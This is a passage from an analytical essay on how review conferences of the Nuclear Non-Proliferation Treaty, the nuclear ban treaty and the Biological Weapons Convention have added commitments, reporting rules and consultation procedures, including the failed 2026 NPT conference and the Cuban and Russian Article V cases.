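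The wording also required very little of the nuclear-weapon states. In Action 15 of the 2010 plan, all states "agree that the Conference on Disarmament should" begin talks at once, within an agreed "comprehensive and balanced programme of work". A nuclear-weapon state could comply by doing nothing, as long as the Conference's members failed to agree on the programme. Some of the five had at least declared that they had stopped producing such material. An early draft in 2026 mentioned these moratoriums, but the final draft did not.

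### The Middle East zone

In 2010 the Arab states obtained a timetable for the 1995 resolution on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which had none. The UN Secretary-General and the resolution's three sponsors, the United States, Russia and Britain, were to appoint a facilitator, find a host, and hold a conference on the zone in 2012 with every state in the region taking part. In the 2010 text, the parties also called the 1995 resolution an essential part of the basis on which they had extended the treaty. This was a concession by the nuclear-weapon states, which had always denied that the extension came with conditions.

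Finland agreed to host, and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, spent two years consulting governments in the region. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place. Israel had not agreed to attend, and the sponsors could not force it to. In 2013 Egypt walked out of the preparatory committee in protest.

At the 2015 conference, Egypt and other Arab states sought a new date that did not depend on Israel's agreement. The draft final document gave the Secretary-General until March 2016 to convene the meeting. The United States rejected this, which blocked adoption of the whole document, including the sections on disarmament and peaceful uses that most delegations were ready to accept.

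The Arab states then took the proposal from the review process to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt decisions by majority vote. The UN has held a yearly conference on the zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States, the two governments whose attendance mattered most, have stayed away.

### Thirteen steps and sixty-four actions

The 2000 final document was the high point of the reviews for states that did not draft the treaty. Its 13 "practical steps" turned the vague duty in Article VI into a list of measures, which is roughly what Mexico had wanted in 1967. The list included the test ban, a fissile material treaty, regular reports, unilateral cuts, lower alert levels and a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policy. The five nuclear-weapon states also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The New Agenda Coalition, a small group of non-nuclear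 states including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, had pressed for these commitments and helped to negotiate them.

The commitments on the list began to fail within two years. One step called for the United States and Russia to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and bring their START II arms-reduction treaty into force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II a day later. By 2003, according to Stoiber, Washington was reported to be considering new warheads for destroying deep bunkers, although it had just agreed to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. In 2005 the United States did not want the conference to treat the steps as its starting point. Non-nuclear states spent part of the 2010 conference regaining commitments they thought they had already secured, and the parties reaffirmed the steps'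 "continued validity".

The 2010 plan is longer than the list of 2000 but not firmer. Of its 64 actions, 22 deal with disarmament, 24 with non-proliferation and 18 with peaceful uses. Only five of the 22 disarmament actions contain a direct commitment by the nuclear-weapon states, and none sets a date for reducing anything. The five have fared as follows:

- *Action 3, further efforts to reduce and eliminate all types of weapon.* The United States and Russia cut their deployed weapons for some years. China is now building up quickly, and France has announced an expansion.
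- *Action 4, New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons.* It entered into force in 2011. The two governments had already signed it a month before the conference, so it is weak evidence of voice. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.
- *Action 5, faster progress on the steps of 2000.* The five reported to the preparatory committee in 2014, as the action required, but the progress itself did not follow.
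- *Action 8, respect for existing security assurances.* Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, despite the assurances it had given in 1994 when Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory.
- *Action 10, ratification of the test ban.* The two that still had to ratify have not done so, and Russia has gone back on its ratification.

Non-nuclear states have done better on the actions that fell mainly to them. In 2010, 18 parties had not brought their basic safeguards agreements with the IAEA into force, and all but a handful have since done so. The number of states applying the stricter Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, has grown from 102 to more than 140. The comparison with nuclear states is not entirely fair, because joining an existing inspection system is easier than dismantling an arsenal, but it still supports the complaint that nuclear and non-nuclear members do not share the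 treaty's burdens equally.

Action 64 called on all states to respect an IAEA decision against armed attacks on nuclear installations. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in 2022, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Both drafting powers had acted against a commitment they helped adopt, and disputes over those acts were central to the failures of the 2022 and 2026 review conferences.

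Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, refer to the "frequent failure" of states to keep to the documents they negotiate. They blame the "collective amnesia" about earlier disarmament promises mainly on the nuclear-weapon states, but they also criticise the non-nuclear ones. At the 2025 preparatory committee, few governments of any group wanted to spend time on whether the parties had carried out the 2010 plan. States can break a promise with little consequence if the states that won it stop asking about it.

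### The 2026 conference

The eleventh conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, when conditions for an agreement were poor. New START had just expired. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran for the second time in less than a year, and Russia still held the Zaporizhzhia plant. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility if another conference failed.

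Viet tried to avoid the usual rush by producing a complete draft early, much as the 2023 working group on reform had suggested. That draft ran to 13 pages, and the fifth and last, which he issued at midnight as the final day began, ran to eight. He kept the wording spare so that delegations would have less to fight over. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, also worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last, and Elbahtimy tracks the late changes.

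| Subject | Earlier drafts | Last draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of disarmament | Disarmament is urgent, and a permanent treaty does not mean permanent possession of nuclear weapons | Neither statement |
| Talks between nuclear powers | A successor to New START | "Constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
| New weapons | Criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals | No criticism |
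| Nuclear weapons on allies' territory | Concern about possible new arrangements | Nothing |
| Reports by nuclear-weapon states | Interactive public sessions in every review cycle | A "private plenary" in the next cycle only |
| North Korea | A call for denuclearisation | Nothing |
| Iran | Findings on its breaches of safeguards, and the attacks on its facilities | One disputed paragraph on Iran's duties, in brackets |
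| Test ban | Nuclear-weapon states should ratify | Nuclear-weapon states should ratify |

The change on reporting was among the most harmful to non-nuclear states. They had asked for years that the five nuclear-weapon states present reports on their arsenals and answer questions about them, because a promise is easier to break when nobody can check it. The weaker provision would still have been new. Under it, the five would have discussed their reports with the other parties, though probably without international organisations or campaign groups present.

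Non-nuclear states kept support for the test ban in the 2026 text. The United States, one of the NPT's drafters, tried to remove that language, and a large majority of delegations refused. The surviving text underlined "the need for nuclear-weapon States to ratify" and to maintain their testing moratoriums. The success was defensive, because the five nuclear-weapon states had already undertaken to ratify in 2010, and the others now had to work hard to keep a statement that they should.

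Viet also dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on nuclear safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections. South Korea, Japan and several European states resented this. Elbahtimy reports that by the last day, many of the treaty's usual supporters did not care whether the conference adopted the draft.

The paragraph on Iran remained. It expressed concern about safeguards breaches in general and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities had been removed.

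The sentence partly repeated Article II, which already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear party, to acquire nuclear weapons. But any party may withdraw from the treaty under Article X, and the word "never" singled out Iran and could imply that it had lost that option. In 1995 the United States had refused to let the conference name Israel, and the parties had settled on a text that named no state. A similar compromise was available in 2026, because the rest of the paragraph dealt with compliance in general terms, but the United States would not accept it.

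Early in the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that he would not put the draft to the conference. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus. He had seen that there was none, he said, and wanted to stay neutral. His decision spared Iran and the United States from having to reject the draft publicly. The American delegate still blamed Iran and said the United States had been ready to accept the last draft. He suggested that the parties might have seen "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process".

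After the draft failed, the United States proposed that the conference adopt the draft's seven paragraphs on reforming the reviews as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it, and China objected to picking out one part of a package. Chatham House, which attributes the proposal to Viet, lists Russia, China and Iran as the states that blocked it.

It was the third such defeat in four years. Russia had prevented agreement in the 2023 working group. At the 2025 preparatory committee, according to Potter and Bidgood, China refused to accept reporting duties unless American allies also reported on the nuclear protection they receive. China's point has some logic, since those allies host nuclear weapons or plan around them. But because China is expanding its arsenal, it also has the most to lose from openness of any nuclear-weapon state. Although China had no part in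 drafting the NPT and joined only in 1992, it behaves like the powers that wrote the treaty when it comes to transparency.

After the conference, Ireland issued a statement on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition, which had expected the nuclear-weapon states to be more flexible, given how much flexibility the non-nuclear states had shown. The parties will meet again in New York in 2031. Elbahtimy calls that meeting the thirteenth review conference, but it will be the twelfth.

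### Regional disputes

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues. Chatham House agrees that a body working by consensus cannot judge wars in progress, and cites the 1985 conference as the better example. Arsenals were near their Cold War peak that year, and Israel had destroyed an inspected Iraqi reactor four years earlier, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach an agreed text.

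The parties addressed the regional dispute in 1985. According to Stoiber, their final document expressed "profound concern about the Israeli military attack" and encouraged immediate help for any party that suffered such an attack. They could agree on this because Israel was not a party and had no vote. In 2026 one of the attackers was the United States, which could block any criticism of itself, and Russia had been in the same position in 2022. A rule against regional issues would suit the drafting powers, because the regional issues at the last two conferences were largely about what those powers had done.

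Regional disputes may also hide other failures. Elbahtimy thinks the clashes over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 concealed wide disappointment with weak drafts, and Chatham House believes something else might have blocked the 2026 draft if Iran had not. Both views are plausible but hard to prove, because delegations never had to decide whether they would accept the rest of each draft.

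### Whether a final document matters

Before the 2026 conference, some of the treaty's supporters had begun to argue that a final document is not very important. A failed conference does not cancel the parties' legal obligations, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, reminded them after the 2026 conference. IAEA inspections do not depend on what delegates agree either. Potter and Bidgood call the final document a "dubious metric" of success, partly because states often ignore what they have agreed, and partly because a consensus text may contain only what no state objects to. Earlier failures also did no obvious lasting harm. The parties agreed on a document in 1985 after failing in 1980, and on a plan in 2010 after failing in 2005.

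Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing". He thinks a treaty's strength comes more from its political authority and governments' willingness to keep investing in it than from its text. Three failures in a row, which had never happened before, show that the parties no longer agree on what the treaty is for or how to sustain it. Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) similarly describes the review process as becoming irrelevant.

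His claim about the treaty as a whole is hard to test, because a loss of authority may not show until a government decides to leave or to build a bomb. Potter and Bidgood mention some warning signs, including Iranian threats to withdraw and renewed interest in nuclear weapons among some countries friendly to the West. But Iran's threats followed air strikes and the prospect of renewed sanctions, so they are weak evidence about the effect of failed conferences.

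Elbahtimy's case is stronger if the question is what the reviews do for states that did not write the treaty. The nuclear-weapon states already have what they most wanted from the NPT, a permanent and inspected ban on nuclear weapons for everyone else. Non-nuclear states have only the final documents to show for fifty years of asking for more. The most recent commitments agreed in those documents date from 2010 and will be 21 years old by 2031.

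They still had reason not to want the 2026 draft. If consensus language stands until the parties revise it, as Stoiber argues, the draft's weaker text might have replaced the stronger text of 2010, and the nuclear-weapon states could then have cited it as the latest agreement. Without it, the 2010 commitments remain the standard, whatever the five do with them. The clearest loss when the draft failed was the planned discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' reports, which the 2010 plan does not provide for.

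Some alternatives to full consensus would require fewer concessions from non-nuclear states. Potter and Bidgood revive proposals by Robert Einhorn, a former American official. He suggested recording in a document that some parties believe one thing and others another, or listing agreed and disputed recommendations separately. The parties took the first approach in 1985, when they adopted a declaration in which almost everyone called for test-ban talks and a minority gave its reasons for putting other measures first. Such a text shows which states refused, though it does not commit them to anything.

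### A treaty the other states wrote

By 2010 many non-nuclear governments had concluded that they could not get a disarmament treaty through the review process. But they did get one useful sentence into that year's final document, in which all parties expressed "deep concern" at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria built on it with three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and their surroundings. After the 2015 review conference failed, a majority in the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a ban.

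These states had changed the forum as well as the subject. A single government can stop a text at an NPT review, but the talks on banning nuclear weapons followed the General Assembly's rules, which required only a two-thirds majority. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, as did nearly all the allies they protect. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it.

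The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the NPT, it has the same rules for every member. It also requires help for victims of nuclear use and testing. It took effect in January 2021. According to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), it has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together just over half of the UN's members.

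The non-nuclear states wrote the ban treaty themselves, so their old complaint about authorship does not apply to it. The nuclear-armed states can now make a version of that complaint, although they chose not to attend the negotiations. The treaty contains strong commitments, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it covers none of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. At NPT reviews, the non-nuclear states meet the governments that own most of those warheads but can seldom get a commitment from them.

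The ban treaty has had some effect on the NPT. Its supporters remain in the NPT, and the last draft of the 2026 final document still referred to the ban, despite the nuclear-weapon states' hostility to it. That hostility can be intense. Potter and Bidgood report that in 2025 several governments with strong disarmament records backed away from a harmless statement on disarmament education because they accepted the argument that it was a cover for promoting the ban.

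### The ban treaty's first review

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president. According to *TPNW First Review Conference* by ICAN, which campaigned for the treaty, the conference was meant to examine how the treaty was working, including an action plan the parties had adopted in Vienna in 2022. An Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), states that 46 states attended as observers and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

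The conference lasted five days. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join. They also asked the nuclear-armed states to keep human control over their weapons, given the risks of using artificial intelligence in command and early-warning systems. An early draft at the NPT conference in May had mentioned human control, but the last version did not.

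Agreement came more easily than at the NPT because the governments most likely to object were absent. The harder test was whether the parties would take on costly obligations. They agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations that offer money. But they put off setting up an international trust fund to help these communities and clean up contaminated land.

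Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. Britain had opened an inquiry concerning the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France widened its compensation law for test victims during the conference. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and test victims in both countries had campaigned for years. Neither government has joined the treaty, and nor have the other states that carried out the more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, so the new programme will depend on voluntary funding.

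## Information exchange and consultation rules added to the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the NPT, the BWC allows no party to keep an arsenal, and its parties have worried more about how to detect cheating. The Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors, no organisation of its own and no requirement that parties report on their activities, including their laboratory work.

### Two accusations that nobody could check

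In April 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at the laboratory and raised the matter in March 1980, while the first review conference was meeting in Geneva. From 1981 it also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Some scientists later argued that the yellow rain was bee droppings.

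The first accusation turned out to be right and the second was probably wrong, but in the early 1980s the Convention gave its parties no way to find this out. Jean Pascal Zanders, a Belgian specialist in chemical and biological weapons, writes that the parties could not deal with either matter through the treaty. The Acronym Institute traces the confidence-building measures to this crisis of trust and to rapid changes in biology.

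The second review conference adopted the measures in September 1986. According to a report on the conference in the legal database vLex, 63 of the 103 parties attended. They agreed to exchange information every year on high-risk laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, to encourage scientists to publish their results, and to promote contacts between researchers. The stated purpose, quoted in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology.

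The diplomats left the details to experts, who met in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987 and worked out what states should report and how. The first exchange took place that year. The third review conference rewrote the system in 1991. Its *Final Document* (1992) kept the four original measures, added a section on military defence research to the first, and created three new measures. The seventh conference revised the forms again in 2011, and they have not changed since.

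### What a state reports

| Form | Contents | History |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories built for the most dangerous microbes: name, address, number and size of the sealed units, type of work, and who pays for it, including any defence ministry | From 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Whether the state has a biological defence programme and, if so, its aims, budget, contractors, staff, laboratory space, the microbes and toxins studied, and recent publications | Added in 1991 |
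| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern: suspected cause, place, symptoms, cases, deaths and response | From 1986 |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research | From 1986 |
| D | Planned conferences and chances for scientists to work together | From 1986; dropped in 2011 |
| E | Whether the state has laws against biological weapons and rules on importing and exporting microbes | Added in 1991; widened in 2011 to laboratory safety and security |
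| F | Any offensive or defensive research programme since 1 January 1946 | Added in 1991 |
| G | Factories that make licensed vaccines for people | Added in 1991 |

Reports are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. The 1991 conference also introduced a cover sheet on which a government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The parties hoped this would encourage states with little to report to take part.

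Because no universal standard for an abnormal outbreak could be found, the 1991 text of Form B lists cases in which a report matters most. These include a disease with no obvious cause, a microbe foreign to the region, and an outbreak near a laboratory that the state has declared on Form A. The last case would have covered Sverdlovsk. The text also encourages governments to invite foreign experts to help with such outbreaks.

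The 2011 changes were modest. The conference dropped form D, widened form E, and removed a yearly table of ordinary infectious diseases from form B. A group of scientists at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington called the result a "marginal make-over" after years of neglect.

The measures are legally weaker than their wording suggests. The 1991 conference agreed that the parties "are to implement" them, but on the basis of mutual cooperation. Only 78 of more than 115 parties attended, and the declaration appealed to the absent ones to take part. Under the International Law Commission's test for conference decisions, the measures look like a practical way of carrying out Article V, the Convention's clause on consultation and cooperation, so they are only politically binding.

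### Who wanted them

Diplomats from non-drafting states did much of the work on these rules. Winfried Lang of Austria presided over the 1986 conference and chaired the 1987 experts' meeting. At the 1991 conference, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina was president, Tibor Tóth of Hungary chaired the drafting committee, and Felix Calderón of Peru coordinated the technical talks on the forms.

It is harder to credit states that did not draft the treaty with the idea for these measures, which responded to a dispute mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington could hope to learn something about Soviet laboratories, and Moscow could appear cooperative without admitting inspectors. Neither gave up much, because each government fills in its own forms and nobody checks them. The result on the test of new commitments is therefore mixed. A yearly report goes well beyond the 1972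 text, but the drafting powers had little reason to resist it.

The more expensive demands were less successful. Many delegations in 1991 wanted a standing body to help the parties between conferences. The conference instead asked the UN Secretary-General to find staff in his disarmament department, and the parties did not create their own office, the Implementation Support Unit, until 2006. Developing countries cared most about Article X, which promises exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. In its 1991 declaration, the conference noted with concern that the gap in biotechnology between rich and poor countries was growing and urged the rich ones to share technology, but it set no amounts or deadlines. Form D, which was supposed to help scientists find partners abroad, was the one form the parties later abandoned.

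### A false report looks like a true one

The Soviet Union joined the exchange from the start while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it in institutes that were officially civilian. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, quotes a February 1991 report in which President George Bush told Congress that the United States had determined that the Soviet Union had kept up an offensive programme since the 1930s and was still violating the Convention. In the same passage, Bush mentioned the 1986 agreement to exchange information on laboratories.

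The third review conference met seven months later. Its declaration expressed concern that some parties had grave doubts about compliance and noted that efforts to resolve them since 1986 had failed, but it did not name any state. The Soviet Union was one of the conference's twenty vice-presidents, which gave it a seat on the committee that drafted this passage and the new forms.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Russia used form F, the new form for declaring past programmes, to acknowledge that an offensive programme had continued until March of that year. Western governments thought the account incomplete. The admission owed more to the change of regime and to scientists who had defected than to the form. No form has a space for declaring a current offensive programme, since every party has already promised not to have one.

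Here a drafting power clearly failed the test of keeping the rules, but the reports still have some use. Other governments can compare a state's list of laboratories with satellite pictures, scientific papers and the testimony of defectors, and ask the state to explain any facility missing from the list. The exchange supplements other sources of information, which the large powers have and most non-drafting states do not.

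### How many states report

By 1991 participation had clearly fallen short of what most parties expected, and it stayed low for decades. CBW Events records a small peak in 2016, when a review conference drew attention to the subject, a dip in 2017 and a rise since then.

| Year | Reports | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | Fewer than 100 in every year | The Convention had 165 parties in 2011 |
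| 2023 | 106 | The first year above 100 |
| 2024 | 113 | About 60 percent of the parties |
| 2025, to 11 August | 101 | 189 parties by then |

Some of the increase comes from new members, as 24 states have joined since the 2011 conference, when Pearson and Sims counted 165 parties. Many reports are also late. The most recent one in the 2025 count, from Nigeria, arrived almost four months after the deadline.

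Two-fifths of BWC members do not submit reports, although the review conferences made that commitment in the name of all members. Russia, the United States and Britain do report, and most of those that do not are smaller states that had no part in drafting the treaty. Some lack staff or have never collected the data. Others may see little point in declaring that they have no defence programme and no high-security laboratory. The pattern is the reverse under the NPT, where most complaints about broken promises concern the nuclear-weapon states.

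Access to the reports is also limited. The public can read a report only if the state that wrote it agrees, according to UNODA's *CBM statistics*, the page of the UN portal that lists submissions. Other parties can see all the reports, but in 1991 the preparatory committee recommended that the UN leave them in their original languages and print no more than two copies for each party. Translating a long report from Russian or Chinese remains a problem for a small ministry.

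*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, restricted access, and a lack of analysis as the main limits on the system. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of non-governmental groups, adds that nobody knows much about how governments use the reports. The parties do not review them together and have no regular occasion to ask a state what an entry means. The group suggested a yearly session for this purpose.

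The parties disagree about the remedy. Shorter forms might bring in more states but would give the others less information, while longer ones could discourage governments that already struggle to complete them. CBW Events notes that even a complete set of reports is not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. A government may gain most from preparing its own report, because health, agriculture and defence officials have to share information and find out what their country's laboratories are doing.

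A working group set up by the ninth review conference in 2022 is leading the latest attempt at reform. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would give states training and technical help, and let those that struggle submit the forms a few at a time, an approach Japan has promoted. It would also start a review of the forms' questions, though not of states' answers, at the tenth review conference, due in 2027, and repeat it in every five-year cycle. The Implementation Support Unit would compile factual information on what states submit, but the draft's section on transparency does not include a meeting at which parties could question one another's reports.

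Russia has also proposed that states report factories that make animal vaccines and military biomedical work on other countries' territory. The second proposal is aimed at American-funded laboratories in former Soviet republics. In August 2026 Russia pressed the group to commit to considering proposals already made, and CBW Events lists Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The group decides by consensus, so even the training programme depends on their agreement. Its last scheduled session is in December 2026.

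### Turning a clause into a procedure

The conferences made more of Article V itself. It obliges the parties to consult each other and cooperate in solving any problem with the Convention, either directly or through the UN, but it does not explain who calls a meeting or when. *Treaties are like roses*, an article by Zanders on his website The Trench, follows how the parties filled this in. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) credits the first review conference, in 1980, with the idea that any party could ask for a meeting of experts open to all. The conferences of 1986 and 1991 turned the idea into a procedure:

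1. The states concerned may first try to settle the matter among themselves.
2. Any party may send a request for a formal meeting to the depositaries, Russia, the United States and Britain, which must inform all parties immediately.
3. The depositaries convene an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements.
4. The formal meeting opens within 60 days of the request. It can consider any problem, suggest ways to clarify it with the help of technical experts, and turn to the UN.

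If there is no consensus, the meeting follows the review conferences' rule on voting. The states that attend share the cost according to the UN's scale of contributions, so the poorest states pay very little. The 1991 conference added a promise to give a "specific, timely response" to any accusation of a breach.

Together these steps gave each party a right to ask another for clarification and a duty to answer such requests. Neither is in the treaty itself. No single state can block the procedure, whereas a permanent member can block Security Council action and any party can block a review conference's final document. Under Article V, a small state can bring a superpower to a meeting in Geneva within two months, at least if the superpower honours the agreement.

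States have been able to request a meeting since 1980, but the United States never requested one about Sverdlovsk or yellow rain. Zanders and Hart record in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that Cuba made the first request in 1997.

### Cuba against the United States

On 21 October 1996 an American aircraft used to spray drug crops crossed Cuba on an authorised flight to Colombia. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province noticed *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that ruins crops, and the infestation soon spread across the island. Cuba suspected that the aircraft had released the insects, and on 26 December it sent a note to the American mission in Havana asking for an explanation. The Americans replied in February that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and had used his smoke generator to mark his position.

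Cuba was not satisfied and turned to the UN. In March it informed the Secretary-General and asked the Food and Agriculture Organization for help against the insects. In April it made a formal accusation in a letter to the Secretary-General, and the State Department dismissed it as "deliberate disinformation". In May it took its case to the UN Disarmament Commission, which discusses principles and makes recommendations, but the commission took no action. On 30 June Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary, to call a meeting under Article V.

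The three depositaries complied, although one of them was the accused state. The informal meeting took place on 31 July, a day after the deadline, and the formal one opened on 25 August, within the sixty-day limit. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 parties in attendance, more than attended the 1991 review conference. Ian Soutar, the British ambassador, chaired the formal meeting, with vice-chairmen from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia.

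The meeting first had to deal with a legal question, because some governments were not sure that the Convention covers insects that damage crops by infesting them. Britain's 1969 draft had mentioned "infection or infestation", but those words were dropped along with the ban on use. The doubters, including the United States, agreed to hear the complaint without conceding the point. A few months earlier, the 1996 declaration on use had removed another possible objection.

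On the first day, Cuba and the United States each made two statements, and other states commented. Cuba asked the meeting to set up an investigation, which the United States opposed on the grounds that it had already answered the charge. The meeting did not act on the request. According to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar told reporters that the flight and the infestation were both clear, but that the delegates had not been able to establish a causal link between them.

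Some parties thought there had been too little time to resolve everything, while others thought the United States had done its duty simply by attending. As a compromise, the meeting let any party submit written observations, including from its own technical experts, by 27 September. Twelve did so. Soutar and his vice-chairmen met three more times, and on 15 December he wrote to all parties that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". His reasons included the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. He also thought the case showed the need for the binding protocol on compliance that the parties were then negotiating.

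### What Cuba obtained

Within eight weeks, Cuba, which had few powerful friends, had made the United States explain itself before 81 states, put its explanation in writing, and answer further comments. No other body Cuba approached had done as much. On the test of agenda, this is about as good a result as a non-drafting state has had under either treaty. The United States also kept a promise that was only politically binding, even though attending brought it no benefit and some embarrassment.

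Cuba did not get an investigation or a finding. Its evidence was thin, mainly that an aircraft had released something and that an outbreak began within two months. But the procedure could not clear the United States. Zanders notes that the United States did not offer to show that the aircraft's equipment was unable to spread insects, or ask for a genetic analysis that might have traced the insects' origin. He also notes that Cuba could have asked the Secretary-General to investigate and did not, which may mean it doubted its case or had made its political point.

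Zanders judges that the meeting managed the conflict well, since the two governments agreed to disagree and let the matter rest. That is a fair reading, but the weaker government may equally have run out of options, and a procedure that ends this way leaves an accuser with nothing to take to the next forum.

### When a drafting power used the procedure

Russia made the second request on 29 June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of prohibited work in Ukrainian laboratories that had received US funding. The meeting opened on 26 August under a Hungarian chairman, György Molnár, and continued in September. Russia had already raised the matter in the Security Council, where the UN's disarmament office said each time that it knew of nothing to support the charge.

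The case also tested the confidence-building measures, which did not stop the accusation. The United States had listed the projects in its yearly reports, and Ukraine had described its work on dangerous microbes to other parties as early as 2004. Zanders points out that many of the documents Russia presented as secret had been on public websites for years. Openness can resolve sincere doubts, but it does little to stop a government that wants a grievance. Similarly, in 2018 Georgia invited other parties to visit a laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had made accusations about for years, and Russia declined because such visits have no formal status under the Convention.

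The meeting ended without agreement on Russia's charges. Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which Cuba had not done. On 2 November 2022 the Council voted on Russia's proposal for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members, which have no veto, abstained.

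## The attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

States were already negotiating the protocol Soutar wanted when Cuba made its complaint. A protocol is a separate treaty that adds to an existing one and binds the states that ratify it. This one would have given the BWC its first inspectors.

### From an expert study to a negotiation

At the 1991 review conference, several governments wanted to start negotiating verification measures at once, but the United States blocked them. Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks, explains in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that Washington thought compliance with the Convention extremely hard to verify, and certainly beyond the ability of any international body. As a compromise, the conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study which verification measures were technically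 feasible. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, but the study kept the subject under discussion until American policy changed.

The American position changed after Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992. His administration still doubted that anyone could verify the Convention, but it thought that more openness about laboratories would deter some violations. In September 1994 the parties held a special conference in Geneva and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to negotiate a legally binding instrument. At the conference, the United States proposed that the new rules be mandatory, cover commercial, academic and government sites, and include inspections at short notice. According to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), the group's mandate included all the American proposals.

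It took in other states' proposals too, because the conference needed consensus. The group had four subjects, and the main blocs cared about different ones:

- *Compliance measures*, such as declarations and inspections, which the Western states wanted.
- *Confidence-building measures*, to build the yearly reports into the new instrument.
- *Definitions and "objective criteria"*, which Russia demanded as the price of its support.
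- *Article X*, which the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on.

Article X promises exchanges for peaceful biology and requires the parties to carry out the Convention without hampering each other's development. Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. Western governments carry out Article III by refusing some export licences, and many of them coordinate their controls informally through the Australia Group. A country that cannot buy a fermenter because of those controls may well think the exporting country is breaking Article X.

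### What the negotiators wrote

The group met 24 times between 1995 and 2001, with about 55 states taking an active part. South Africa, which had not drafted the Convention, submitted 78 of the more than 450 working papers. That was nearly as many as the Convention's three depositaries submitted together (Britain 44, Russia 27 and the United States 16). The number of papers measures effort better than influence, but it does show that the drafting powers did not control the work this time.

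By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March the chair, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a compromise text of 218 pages. Pearson and colleagues, who had followed the talks from British universities, compared the protocol with what the parties had without it.

| Purpose | The Convention alone | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what laboratories exist | Yearly reports, which many states do not send | Mandatory declarations, with measures against states that fail to submit them |
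| Checking the declarations | Nothing | Analysis by a permanent staff, and visits to declared sites chosen at random |
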